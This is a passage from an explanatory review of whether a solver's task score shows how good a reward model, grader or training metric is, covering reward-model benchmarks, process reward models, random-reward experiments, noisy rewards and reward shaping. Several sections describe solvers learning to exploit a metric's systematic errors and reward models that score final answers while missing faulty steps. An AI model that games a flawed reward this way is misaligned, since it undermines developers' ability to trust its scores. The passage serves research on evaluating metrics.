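The standard version is best on both measures, but across all nine versions the correlation between solver score and grader agreement is almost exactly zero. Noise must explain part of this, because the solver scores span only 1.7 points and the grader's agreement varies by up to 6 points between runs of the same version.

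Even so, in the last row, where the rule for choosing tasks was removed, the solver still made 84% of its usual gain while the grader finished 5.2 points below where it started. A developer who looked only at the solver's score would have concluded that this grader was nearly as good as the standard one.

The harmful prompts told the solver to speculate and omit its sources, and told the grader to ignore accuracy and be "as subjective as possible". Starting from these prompts, the solver gained 4.7 points and the grader 0.8. About 1.7 of the solver's points only made up for the bad prompt, since it began at 91.1 and a solver with an empty prompt scores 92.8. The grader began at 68.0%, about the same as with an empty prompt or a published judging prompt. Either Opus 4.8 mostly ignored its grading instructions, or the 78 pairs don't test what those instructions changed.

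Task score and agreement also diverge with other models. With GPT-5.6 Sol on τ²-Bench, the solver's score rose from 83.3 to 89.6 while the grader's agreement fell slightly, from 74.1% to 73.6%. On SpreadsheetBench, the same model's solver score barely changed, from 62.2 to 62.9, while its grader's agreement rose from 45.0% to 55.0%.

Some evidence suggests that the agents help each other. When the team kept the solver fixed and trained only the grader, finance agreement rose just 0.9 points, to 68.8%, compared with 7.1 points when both agents changed. A changing solver probably gives the update agent a wider range of mistakes to learn from. If so, the solver's new outputs improved the grader, but the solver's score still doesn't measure how much the grader improved.

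### Ten reward models, each judged by the others

DUET compares only a few graders, while studies of reward models cover many more and can deliberately vary the metric's accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. It then treated each model in turn as ground truth and the other nine as imperfect metrics, which gave 90 combinations.

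For each combination, they measured pairwise agreement (which they call accuracy) and what amounts to retained lift. The stand-in for ground truth scored the solvers' answers. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Kendall's tau was 0.66 and 0.47, which means the two measures ordered about 83% and 73% of pairs of combinations the same way.

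The abstract calls this a "weak positive correlation", which seems to understate it. But the reversed labels made some reward models much worse than others, and a wide range of quality raises a correlation, as it did with the mismatched captions. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce considerably different solvers.

A simple model shows what a perfect relationship would look like. Suppose that a metric's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. If *a* is the metric's pairwise agreement, best-of-N selection then has a retained lift of

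$$\sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

At 60% agreement, 31% of the lift would remain, compared with 71% at 75% agreement and 95% at 90%. Under those assumptions, measuring either quantity would be enough to calculate the other.

Wen and colleagues started from the same assumptions and derived a similar curve relating accuracy to over-optimisation, but some of their combinations of metric and stand-in for ground truth were far from it. True scores hardly dropped as selection became stronger with one stand-in, but with another they dropped under nearly every metric, including metrics of similar accuracy. A plausible reason is that a real metric's errors aren't independent noise, and some kinds of error are much easier for a solver to exploit.

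The best test pairs also depend on how the developer will use the metric. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome best when each pair combined a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, it did so when each pair combined a top answer with a middling one, presumably because PPO had pushed the solver towards answers of that quality. Accuracy on coding questions had a correlation of 0.72 with best-of-N results on coding and 0.53 with PPO results. For mathematics, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.15.

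Testing five answers per question instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results slightly, from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the statistic.

The experiment is unusually well controlled but artificial. Every stand-in for ground truth was a reward model built from the same language model as the metrics it was used to evaluate. The PPO runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting solver, which probably made the metrics' flaws more harmful than they would be in ordinary use.

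### An earlier claim that moderate accuracy is best

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with reward models saved at many stages of their own training. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 44% to 77%, depending on the task. For relevance, factuality and completeness alike, the best-performing language model was trained with a reward model of moderate accuracy.

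This is weak evidence that moderate accuracy is an advantage. Three other reward models scored the solvers, and they were right only 70%, 78% and 71% of the time, about as often as the most accurate reward models in the experiment. The comparison is also between the single most accurate reward model and the best of many others, so a moderately accurate one could easily come out ahead by luck. Still, the result fits the general finding that the most accurate metric needn't produce the best solver. In theory, a less accurate metric can be the better guide for several reasons, but this experiment doesn't isolate them.

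### Which measure of agreement predicts what people prefer?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each guided by a different reward model. To avoid judging these versions with more reward models, they put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

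The procedure was the same for every reward model. Each model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one in a training pair, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The solver then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers without generating new ones during training.

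The nine solvers scored between 1172 and 1216 on the Arena's scale, where a lead of 44 points means winning about 56% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the untrained model, which scored 1178.

Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements of the reward models would have predicted this order. The best predictor was how often a reward model agreed with people's choices between two answers. They also had each reward model rank 20 chatbots, but the Spearman and Kendall correlations between its ranking and the human one predicted almost nothing. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the results.

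It makes sense that the rankings failed, because training involved choosing between answers to the same prompt, which is a segment-level decision, while ranking chatbots tests system-level agreement.

Agreement in a reward model's weakest categories predicted results better than its average agreement did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because the solver can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

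The headline correlation between the benchmark and the human votes is 0.77. With only nine solvers, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also one of the highest of many correlations, computed for 12 measures across 12 domains, so some of it is probably luck. Individual reward models can break the pattern. On questions with checkable answers, InternLM2-20B-Reward chose the correct answer 63% of the time and the smaller InternLM2-7B-Reward 60%, but the smaller model's solver scored higher in the Arena, 1204 to 1173.

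### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning give different answers

*RewardBench 2* tested reward models in both uses. The benchmark gives a reward model four answers to each question, usually with one correct, so guessing would score about 25%. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from the same solver on seven other benchmarks. Their *RewardBench 2* scores and task scores had a correlation of 0.87. The earlier *RM-Bench* (2024) reported a similar link between its scores and best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

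Reinforcement learning is far more expensive, so the team ran PPO with only 17 reward models. All the runs began from that same solver, which averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used to test the result. Four of the reward models show the range of outcomes:

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 task score | Task score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the solver, most accurate | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
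| Same family, least accurate of nine decent ones | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Different family, most accurate of all | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The two task scores come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The most accurate of the 17 reward models was also the best at choosing among finished answers, but using it for PPO raised the solver's score by only 0.4 points. The nine decent reward models from the solver's own family all produced solvers that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and within that group, reward models with higher benchmark scores did not produce better solvers.

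Benchmark score and PPO result have a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but this depends almost entirely on the models that were sabotaged. The correlation falls to 0.21 without the worst one and to −0.31 without the worst two. Task scores after PPO could therefore be used to identify a terrible metric, but not to pick the best of several reasonable ones.

The team attributes the gap to a mismatch between the reward model and the solver. PPO worked much less well when the reward model came from a different family from the solver, or was trained on different questions from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting solver didn't remove the gap, and scores on other reward model benchmarks didn't predict it either. The spread of a reward model's scores, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses, may also matter.

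Even the strong link with best-of-N depends on the solver. The developers chose a weak one because stronger solvers got more of the 16 answers right. A reward model then has fewer chances to pick a wrong answer, so good and bad reward models get similar task scores. As solvers improve, the task score becomes a less sensitive test of the metric, unless the tasks also get harder.

### Right answers with wrong steps

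In the best-of-N experiments on mathematics, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, but a process reward model is supposed to check every step. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. It was motivated by the concern that best-of-N gains are too coarse a measure of this ability and depend heavily on which solver wrote the solutions.

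Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two tests directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models on three sets of step labels, which came from human annotators, a language model acting as judge, and Monte Carlo estimation. In Monte Carlo estimation, a solver continues from a given step eight times, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right final answer.

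| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 task score | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and one on solutions that don't. The two tests rank the three reward models in opposite orders. The models differ much more on ProcessBench than in task score, where the differences are small and all three did worse than taking the most common final answer among the eight, which scored 66.2.

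One cause is that solvers often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially on harder problems. Suppose only one of eight solutions has the right answer, and only because two mistakes cancel out. A perfect step checker would reject that solution and lose the point, while a reward model that scores only the final line could accept it and gain the point.

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. The model trained on human labels located the wrong step in 38% of them on average. One trained on Math-Shepherd, an existing set of Monte Carlo labels, located it in only 4%, yet its best-of-8 score was just 0.6 points lower.

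Some process reward models also seem to have come to score mainly the final answer. A solution's overall score is usually the product or the minimum of its step scores, so the lowest-scoring step matters most. For four of the published models, the last step, which normally contains the answer, scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions.

The two scores do not always rank models in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues also built two reward models using only examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a model acting as judge agreed on where the error was. These two did better than the other process reward models on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Across all twelve reward models in the final comparison, the correlation between the two scores is 0.70, but it drops to 0.31 without the team's own two models.

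The sharpest contrast is between two models of the same size. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which learned to score whole solutions, reached 68.9 on best-of-8 and 38.9 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the team's two models, reached 69.3 and 78.3. A developer who saw only the best-of-8 scores, which differ by 0.4 points, might reasonably choose the cheaper model without learning that the second is about twice as good at finding errors.

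Later work has adopted both tests, but the results still depend on scoring choices. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in scoring a solution by the product of its step scores for some process reward models and by the minimum step score for others. For three of the models, it sets the cutoff between right and wrong steps at the value that gives the best result on the mathematics portion of ProcessBench, so their scores on that portion are probably somewhat too high.

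## Can the score rise when the metric says little or nothing about correctness?

With some models, the score can rise even when the metric is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics with random rewards, and its test score rose almost three-quarters as much as it did with correct rewards.

### Training on coin flips

Shao and colleagues trained a solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is a small model specialised for mathematics. They used GRPO, an algorithm in which the solver writes a group of answers to each question. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The researchers varied the rule that gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, then tested the solver on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

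| Answers that earn a reward | Rise in points | Retained lift |
|---|---|---|
| Those that match the answer key | 29.1 | 100% |
| Those that match the untrained solver's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| Those that win a coin flip | 21.4 | 74% |
| Those that put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 | 47% |

To reward wrong answers, the team found the solver's most common answer to each training question, kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched it. They also tried rewarding answers at random, with a probability of 70%, 30% or 0.1%. The probability changed how quickly the score rose, but it eventually gained 15 to 20 points in every case. Giving every answer a 0 had no effect, because no answer then scores above the average.

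The coin-flip result shows that a retained lift of zero is the wrong baseline. If the scale starts at that result instead, rewarding the most common answer retains (27.1 − 21.4) / (29.1 − 21.4) = 74% of the lift, down from 93%. That would still look respectable for an evolved metric. DUET's grader, for example, retained 63% on GDPval, although the tasks and methods are too different for a direct comparison. But rewarding wrong answers retains 35% on this scale, so even the adjusted figure doesn't measure how well a metric recognises right answers.

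How much random or wrong rewards raise the score depends heavily on the model and the test. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rewards assigned by coin flip raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards clearly did better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

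### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most of them reported much lower starting scores than the models' developers or standardised evaluations had. They suspect that training mainly taught the models to fit the test's format, which a better prompt could have done without any training.

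Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives the correct starting score as 64.3%, not 49.4%. If the scores after training were accurate, coin-flip rewards raised the score from that starting point by 6.5 points, wrong rewards by 9.2 and correct rewards by 14.2, while the reward for boxed answers slightly lowered it.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the Spurious Rewards team, supports part of this objection. Using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to within about two points of that of the model trained on coin flips.

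The objection makes it less likely that random rewards improved the solver's reasoning, but it doesn't make the task score better evidence about a metric. About half of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards would also disappear if the gain were measured from the higher starting score. A developer who starts with a badly prompted solver could easily credit the metric with gains that come from fixing the prompt.

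### Does clipping explain it?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push each answer's probability up as much as down on average. If a good solver gets most answers right, most of the rewarded answers would be right, but so would most of the penalised ones, so the solver's accuracy doesn't explain why random rewards would help.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the imbalance comes from clipping, a feature of GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its old value. If the multiple is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, clipping might therefore strengthen the solver's existing tendencies.

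Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its solution, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of those without. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points to the score, roughly half of the gain. Other changes, such as less repetition, may account for some of the rest.

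This also helps explain why the effect didn't carry over to Llama, which didn't usually write code. Making the untrained models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The evidence that clipping explains the gains is mixed. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from coin-flip rewards without clipping, though some runs improved by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model and often saw gains without clipping, while some of their runs with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it.

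That calculation is inconclusive because it compares only sizes. With random rewards, the ordinary signal averages out to zero, but a small bias can add up if it is always in the same direction. The gains without clipping are stronger evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

### Had the model already seen the test?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorised some of MATH-500 before this training began. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models had to complete each problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If it did memorise them, random rewards might raise the score by making the model more likely to recall stored answers.

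*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random and wrong rewards did not.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found further signs of recall inside the model. As it trained on wrong rewards, it assigned a higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the text of the problems, which would be unlikely if it were learning to reason about them. The researchers could also raise or lower its performance on leaked problems by changing the strength of particular groups of neurons.

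Yan and colleagues found only small gains on LiveMathBench, a test the model had probably not seen. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that it had learned something general, such as how to lay out an answer.

Leaked problems are therefore a good explanation for part of the rise on MATH-500, but they don't explain every case. Chen and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same problems, did not make similar gains, although Shao and colleagues did see it improve more slowly. Random rewards have since raised scores on newly generated problems too, which is a more serious difficulty for this explanation.

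### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to a solver that is usually right. Suppose it writes *G* answers to a question and $n_c$ of them are right. Added up over the right answers, a perfect metric's rewards exceed the group average by

$$n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

For 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. Coin flips remove all of it on average, so a solver with 14 right answers loses less. The random pushes on its right answers also vary less, which fits the steadier training that Chen and colleagues observed in stronger models.

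Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama-8B trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, though its training broke down about 50 steps later. Leaked test problems could still explain this gain, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and the model it learned from showed signs of having seen MATH-500. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, the gains mostly disappeared.

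The formula explains why random rewards might do less damage to a strong solver, but not why they would improve it.

### Same answers, same rewards, different gains

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the quality of the answers from the model that learns from them. They used two published training snapshots of the model OLMo-2. The earlier snapshot comes from the end of pre-training on general text. The later one was trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

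Each snapshot wrote answers to arithmetic word problems, and a coin flip gave each answer a reward. Both snapshots then trained on each set of answers with identical rewards:

| Answers written by | Snapshot trained | Starting score | Average gain in points | Best final score in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
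| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both snapshots gained more from the later one's answers, so answer quality seems to matter. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the later snapshot gained more from either set of answers, even though the same number of wrong answers earned rewards by chance.

The best scores are less informative than the averages, because picking the best of 16 runs requires the answer key. The later snapshot gained an average of 26.8 points in eight further runs where it trained on its own new answers. Four of those runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, accounted for most of the gain. Mao and colleagues repeated the test on twelve snapshots from this later stage, and the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, exceeding 10 points for only three snapshots.

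All of these problems were newly generated, so recalling leaked answers can't fully explain the gains. But the models had presumably seen many similar problems. Wu and colleagues also found no such gains on their own generated problems, possibly because they used different models and problems.

A further experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model therefore became much better at arithmetic in some runs without training on any valid arithmetic problems or receiving any information about which answers were right.

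Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards cannot supply information about correctness. Nothing in random-reward training depends on the answer key, so replacing the key would not change the probability of any training outcome. A score gain from such a run therefore cannot be evidence that its rewards were valid.

Mao and colleagues explain the gains by reachability, their term for how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. Random updates sometimes strengthen a useful ability that the model already has but seldom uses. This explanation fits the evidence best, though it is closer to a description than a mechanism. They acknowledge that the models may only have learned a more reliable way of producing their answers.

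The solver can also make a good metric look useless. A very early OLMo-2 snapshot gained 0.4 points from perfectly correct rewards and 0.5 from random ones, so a developer who had only that snapshot would see almost no difference between them. The snapshot from the end of pre-training gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones.

Similar gains can occur without changing the solver's weights. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts reward messages into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B while it works on a question. Misleading messages raised accuracy above the plain baseline, though less than accurate ones did. The paper suggests that a message saying an answer is wrong leads the model to reconsider a hard question, whatever the message is based on. Loops that rewrite prompts or pass on critiques could benefit in the same way from a metric that carries no information.

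### Random errors shrink the signal

Most real metrics fall somewhere between an answer key and a coin. Suppose a metric has a false-positive rate of $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate of $\rho^-$, and that its errors are random, so they depend only on whether the answer is right. A right answer earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is the Youden index:

$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

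*J* is 1 for a perfect metric, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a metric that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Rogan and Gladen's correction divides by *J*.

If a share *p* of the answers in a group are right, the group's average reward is expected to be $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives

$$\text{right: } (1 - \rho^-) - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J(1-p)$$

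$$\text{wrong: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Jp) = -Jp$$

With a perfect metric these would be $1 - p$ and $-p$, so random errors multiply both by *J*. For example, suppose 4 of 10 answers are right and the metric accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, so *J* is 0.5. Right answers earn 0.7 on average, wrong ones earn 0.2, and the group's average is 0.4. Right answers therefore get a push of +0.3 and wrong ones a push of −0.2. A perfect metric would give +0.6 and −0.4. The errors halve the signal, but right answers still become more likely. If *J* were −0.5 the pushes would be −0.3 and +0.2, and the solver would learn to be wrong. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of these pushes but not their direction.)

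If each pair has one right and one wrong answer and ties count as half, pairwise agreement equals (1 + *J*)/2. A metric with 60% agreement, which is little better than chance, therefore has a *J* of 0.2, and one with 95% agreement has a *J* of 0.9. Both push the solver in the same direction, so with enough training it might reach similar scores with either metric.

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of the whole training process. Gupta and Joshi write that it predicts slower learning when *J* is positive, aimless drift when *J* is zero and collapse when *J* is negative, and that experiments on code matched these predictions.

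*J* can differ widely between checkers for the same task. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.50.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, studied how noisy rewards affect a model learning to reason. For some of the training questions, they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones. With 40% of questions reversed in this way, *J* is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise.

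That is a retained lift of 95% from rewards that were right only 60% of the time. Much of the rise may have come from learning how to present an answer, since Shao and colleagues, using a different set-up, measured the same model at 41.6% before training. The retained lift from that starting point would still be 89%.

Lv and colleagues also ran something close to a random-reward control. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which makes *J* zero, the model learned nothing. So the gain with 40% reversed probably depended on the small amount of information left in the rewards, unlike much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain in the coin-flip experiment.

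Other results are much less reassuring. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although *J* was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also cite Plesner et al., who found that errors did more harm when they affected single answers than when they affected whole groups of answers. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of the noise-free run, but reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In experiments by El Mansouri et al., random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Some of that loss may come from the set-up, because the runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting solver and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

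Two metrics with the same *J* can also affect the solver differently. In Rad and colleagues' code experiments with *J* at 0.3, the solver scored 16.0 when most of the errors rejected right answers and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones. Without errors, it scored 20.8.

The formula is least reliable when errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with up to 81% accuracy left the solver worse than when it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Random errors at 81% accuracy should have done comparatively little harm. Real judges repeat their mistakes on similar answers, and a solver can learn to exploit some of these mistakes.

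When only wrong answers were rewarded, the score rose by 24.1 points. It should have fallen, because right answers earned nothing and *J* was therefore negative. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the solver still had to finish with a readable answer to earn a reward. Supposedly wrong labels can also be correct, as 16.4% were in an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, because of mistakes in the answer key or failures to recognise an equivalent answer. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes earlier claims that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only about 5%.

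### Running the control

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training on uninformative rewards as a diagnostic control. In a random-reward control, the developer repeats the training or search with scores that carry no information about correctness and keeps everything else the same. A simple way to get such scores is to shuffle the metric's scores among answers to the same question, which preserves their average and spread.

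One control run is often too few. Half of the eight random-reward runs on the later OLMo-2 snapshot showed large gains, so a developer who ran a single control would have about an even chance of missing the effect. With three runs, the chance of missing it in all three would be about one in eight.

If the real metric clearly beats the random control, its scores probably contained useful information, but that information may not have been about correctness. A solver that often omits its final answer could improve a lot with a metric that only checks whether there is one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend also using a control that rewards format alone.

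Researchers can't safely infer the control's result from published experiments either. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train anything larger than 32 billion parameters. The gain from random rewards could be quite different for the much larger models that leading companies now train.

Without a control, a rise in task score doesn't show that the metric's scores caused it. Random rewards alone raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 20 points. The same rise in a solver known not to benefit from random rewards would be good evidence that the metric's scores contained some useful information. It wouldn't show how much, since rewards that were right only 60% of the time brought Qwen2.5-7B within four points of the score it reached with noise-free rewards.

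## Can a metric that disagrees with ground truth be the better guide?

A metric that disagrees with ground truth can be the better guide, because guiding a learner and measuring quality are different tasks. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for keeping a steady beat through several wrong notes, although a competition judge would mark the same performance down. The praise is useful if the pupil improves, even if it would not be valid as a mark, which has to fit the performance regardless of who is playing.

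### Different numbers, same best behaviour

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards to make a task easier to learn, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which behaviour is best:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the situation before a step and *s'* is the situation after it. The potential Φ is any number the designer assigns to each situation, such as its closeness to the goal. The discount factor γ, which is below 1 in this example, makes later rewards count for less.

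Suppose a robot starts in a hallway. It can step into a cupboard for 5 points or go through the kitchen to the garden for 10 points, and reaching either place ends the task. With γ at 0.9, the cupboard is worth 5 and the garden is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The designer now sets the potential at 2 for the hallway, 6 for the kitchen, and 0 for the cupboard and the garden.

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Shaped reward |
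|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway to cupboard | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Hallway to kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Kitchen to garden | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| Kitchen to hallway | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2 | −4.2 |

With the shaped rewards, the cupboard is worth 3 and the garden is worth 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7. Both totals are 2 lower than before, so the garden is still better by 4 points. The difference always stays the same because the robot gains a room's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so only the potential of the starting room remains.

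The two reward functions rank the possible first steps differently, since the original gives more for the cupboard and the shaped version gives more for the kitchen. A robot that looks only one step ahead would choose the cupboard with the original rewards but reach the garden with the shaped ones. A robot that plans two steps ahead would reach the garden with either.

Extra rewards that don't come from a potential can favor the wrong behavior. If the designer gave 3.4 points for entering the kitchen and subtracted nothing for leaving it, going to the garden would be worth 12.4 points, but walking back and forth forever would be worth 17.9. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards of this kind.

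Reward shaping that preserves the best behaviour doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that the benefit also depends on the task's own rewards and on the learner's initial estimates of each action's value. They found that adding a constant to the potential function can make shaping more effective.

This type of shaping can't explain much disagreement between metrics for language models. When a metric scores a whole answer at once, there is only one step, so shaping shifts the score of every answer to a question by the same amount. That could ruin the metric's accuracy at a fixed pass mark, but it wouldn't change which of two answers to the same question scores higher.

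### The best reward for a limited learner

A reward can also help when it really does favour different things from the designer. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward as the one that leads a particular learner to the best results by the designer's own standard:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

*R* is the set of rewards under consideration, $h_r$ is everything the learner does over its lifetime when it learns from reward *r*, and *F* is the designer's objective. (This *F* is unrelated to the extra reward above.) The average is over the environments the learner might face. The definition does not require $r^*$ to resemble *F*.

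In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The objective adds one point for every time step the animal isn't hungry. Drinking adds no points, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, two states that earn the same score under the objective.

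All the reward functions that beat the best reward based on food alone penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough. With enough time, the animal could presumably learn the value of water from its effect on later meals, but it lived for only 75,000 steps and learned sooner with a direct penalty.

The difference is clearer in a second experiment, where food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the animal's life. Until then, the objective was zero whatever the animal did. The best reward encouraged opening boxes from the start, so the animal already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

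Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied limits on the learner more directly. A simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors, and each time it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it can't keep track of which corridors it has already checked. The best reward they found was

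$$R = 0.147 \times (\text{1 if the bird has just eaten}) + 0.989 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same square. Repeating a move after ten steps earns 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 600 |
| Learns from the designer's own objective | 1 |
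| Learns from the best reward found | 7,450 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 11,530 |

The designer's objective perfectly measures how many worms a bird eats, but a bird that learned from it did far worse than one that moved at random, presumably because it kept returning to places it had already checked. The reward that worked best is a poor measure of worms eaten, since a bird could collect most of it by visiting the corridors without eating anything. It worked because it made the bird search systematically, which partly made up for the bird's lack of memory.

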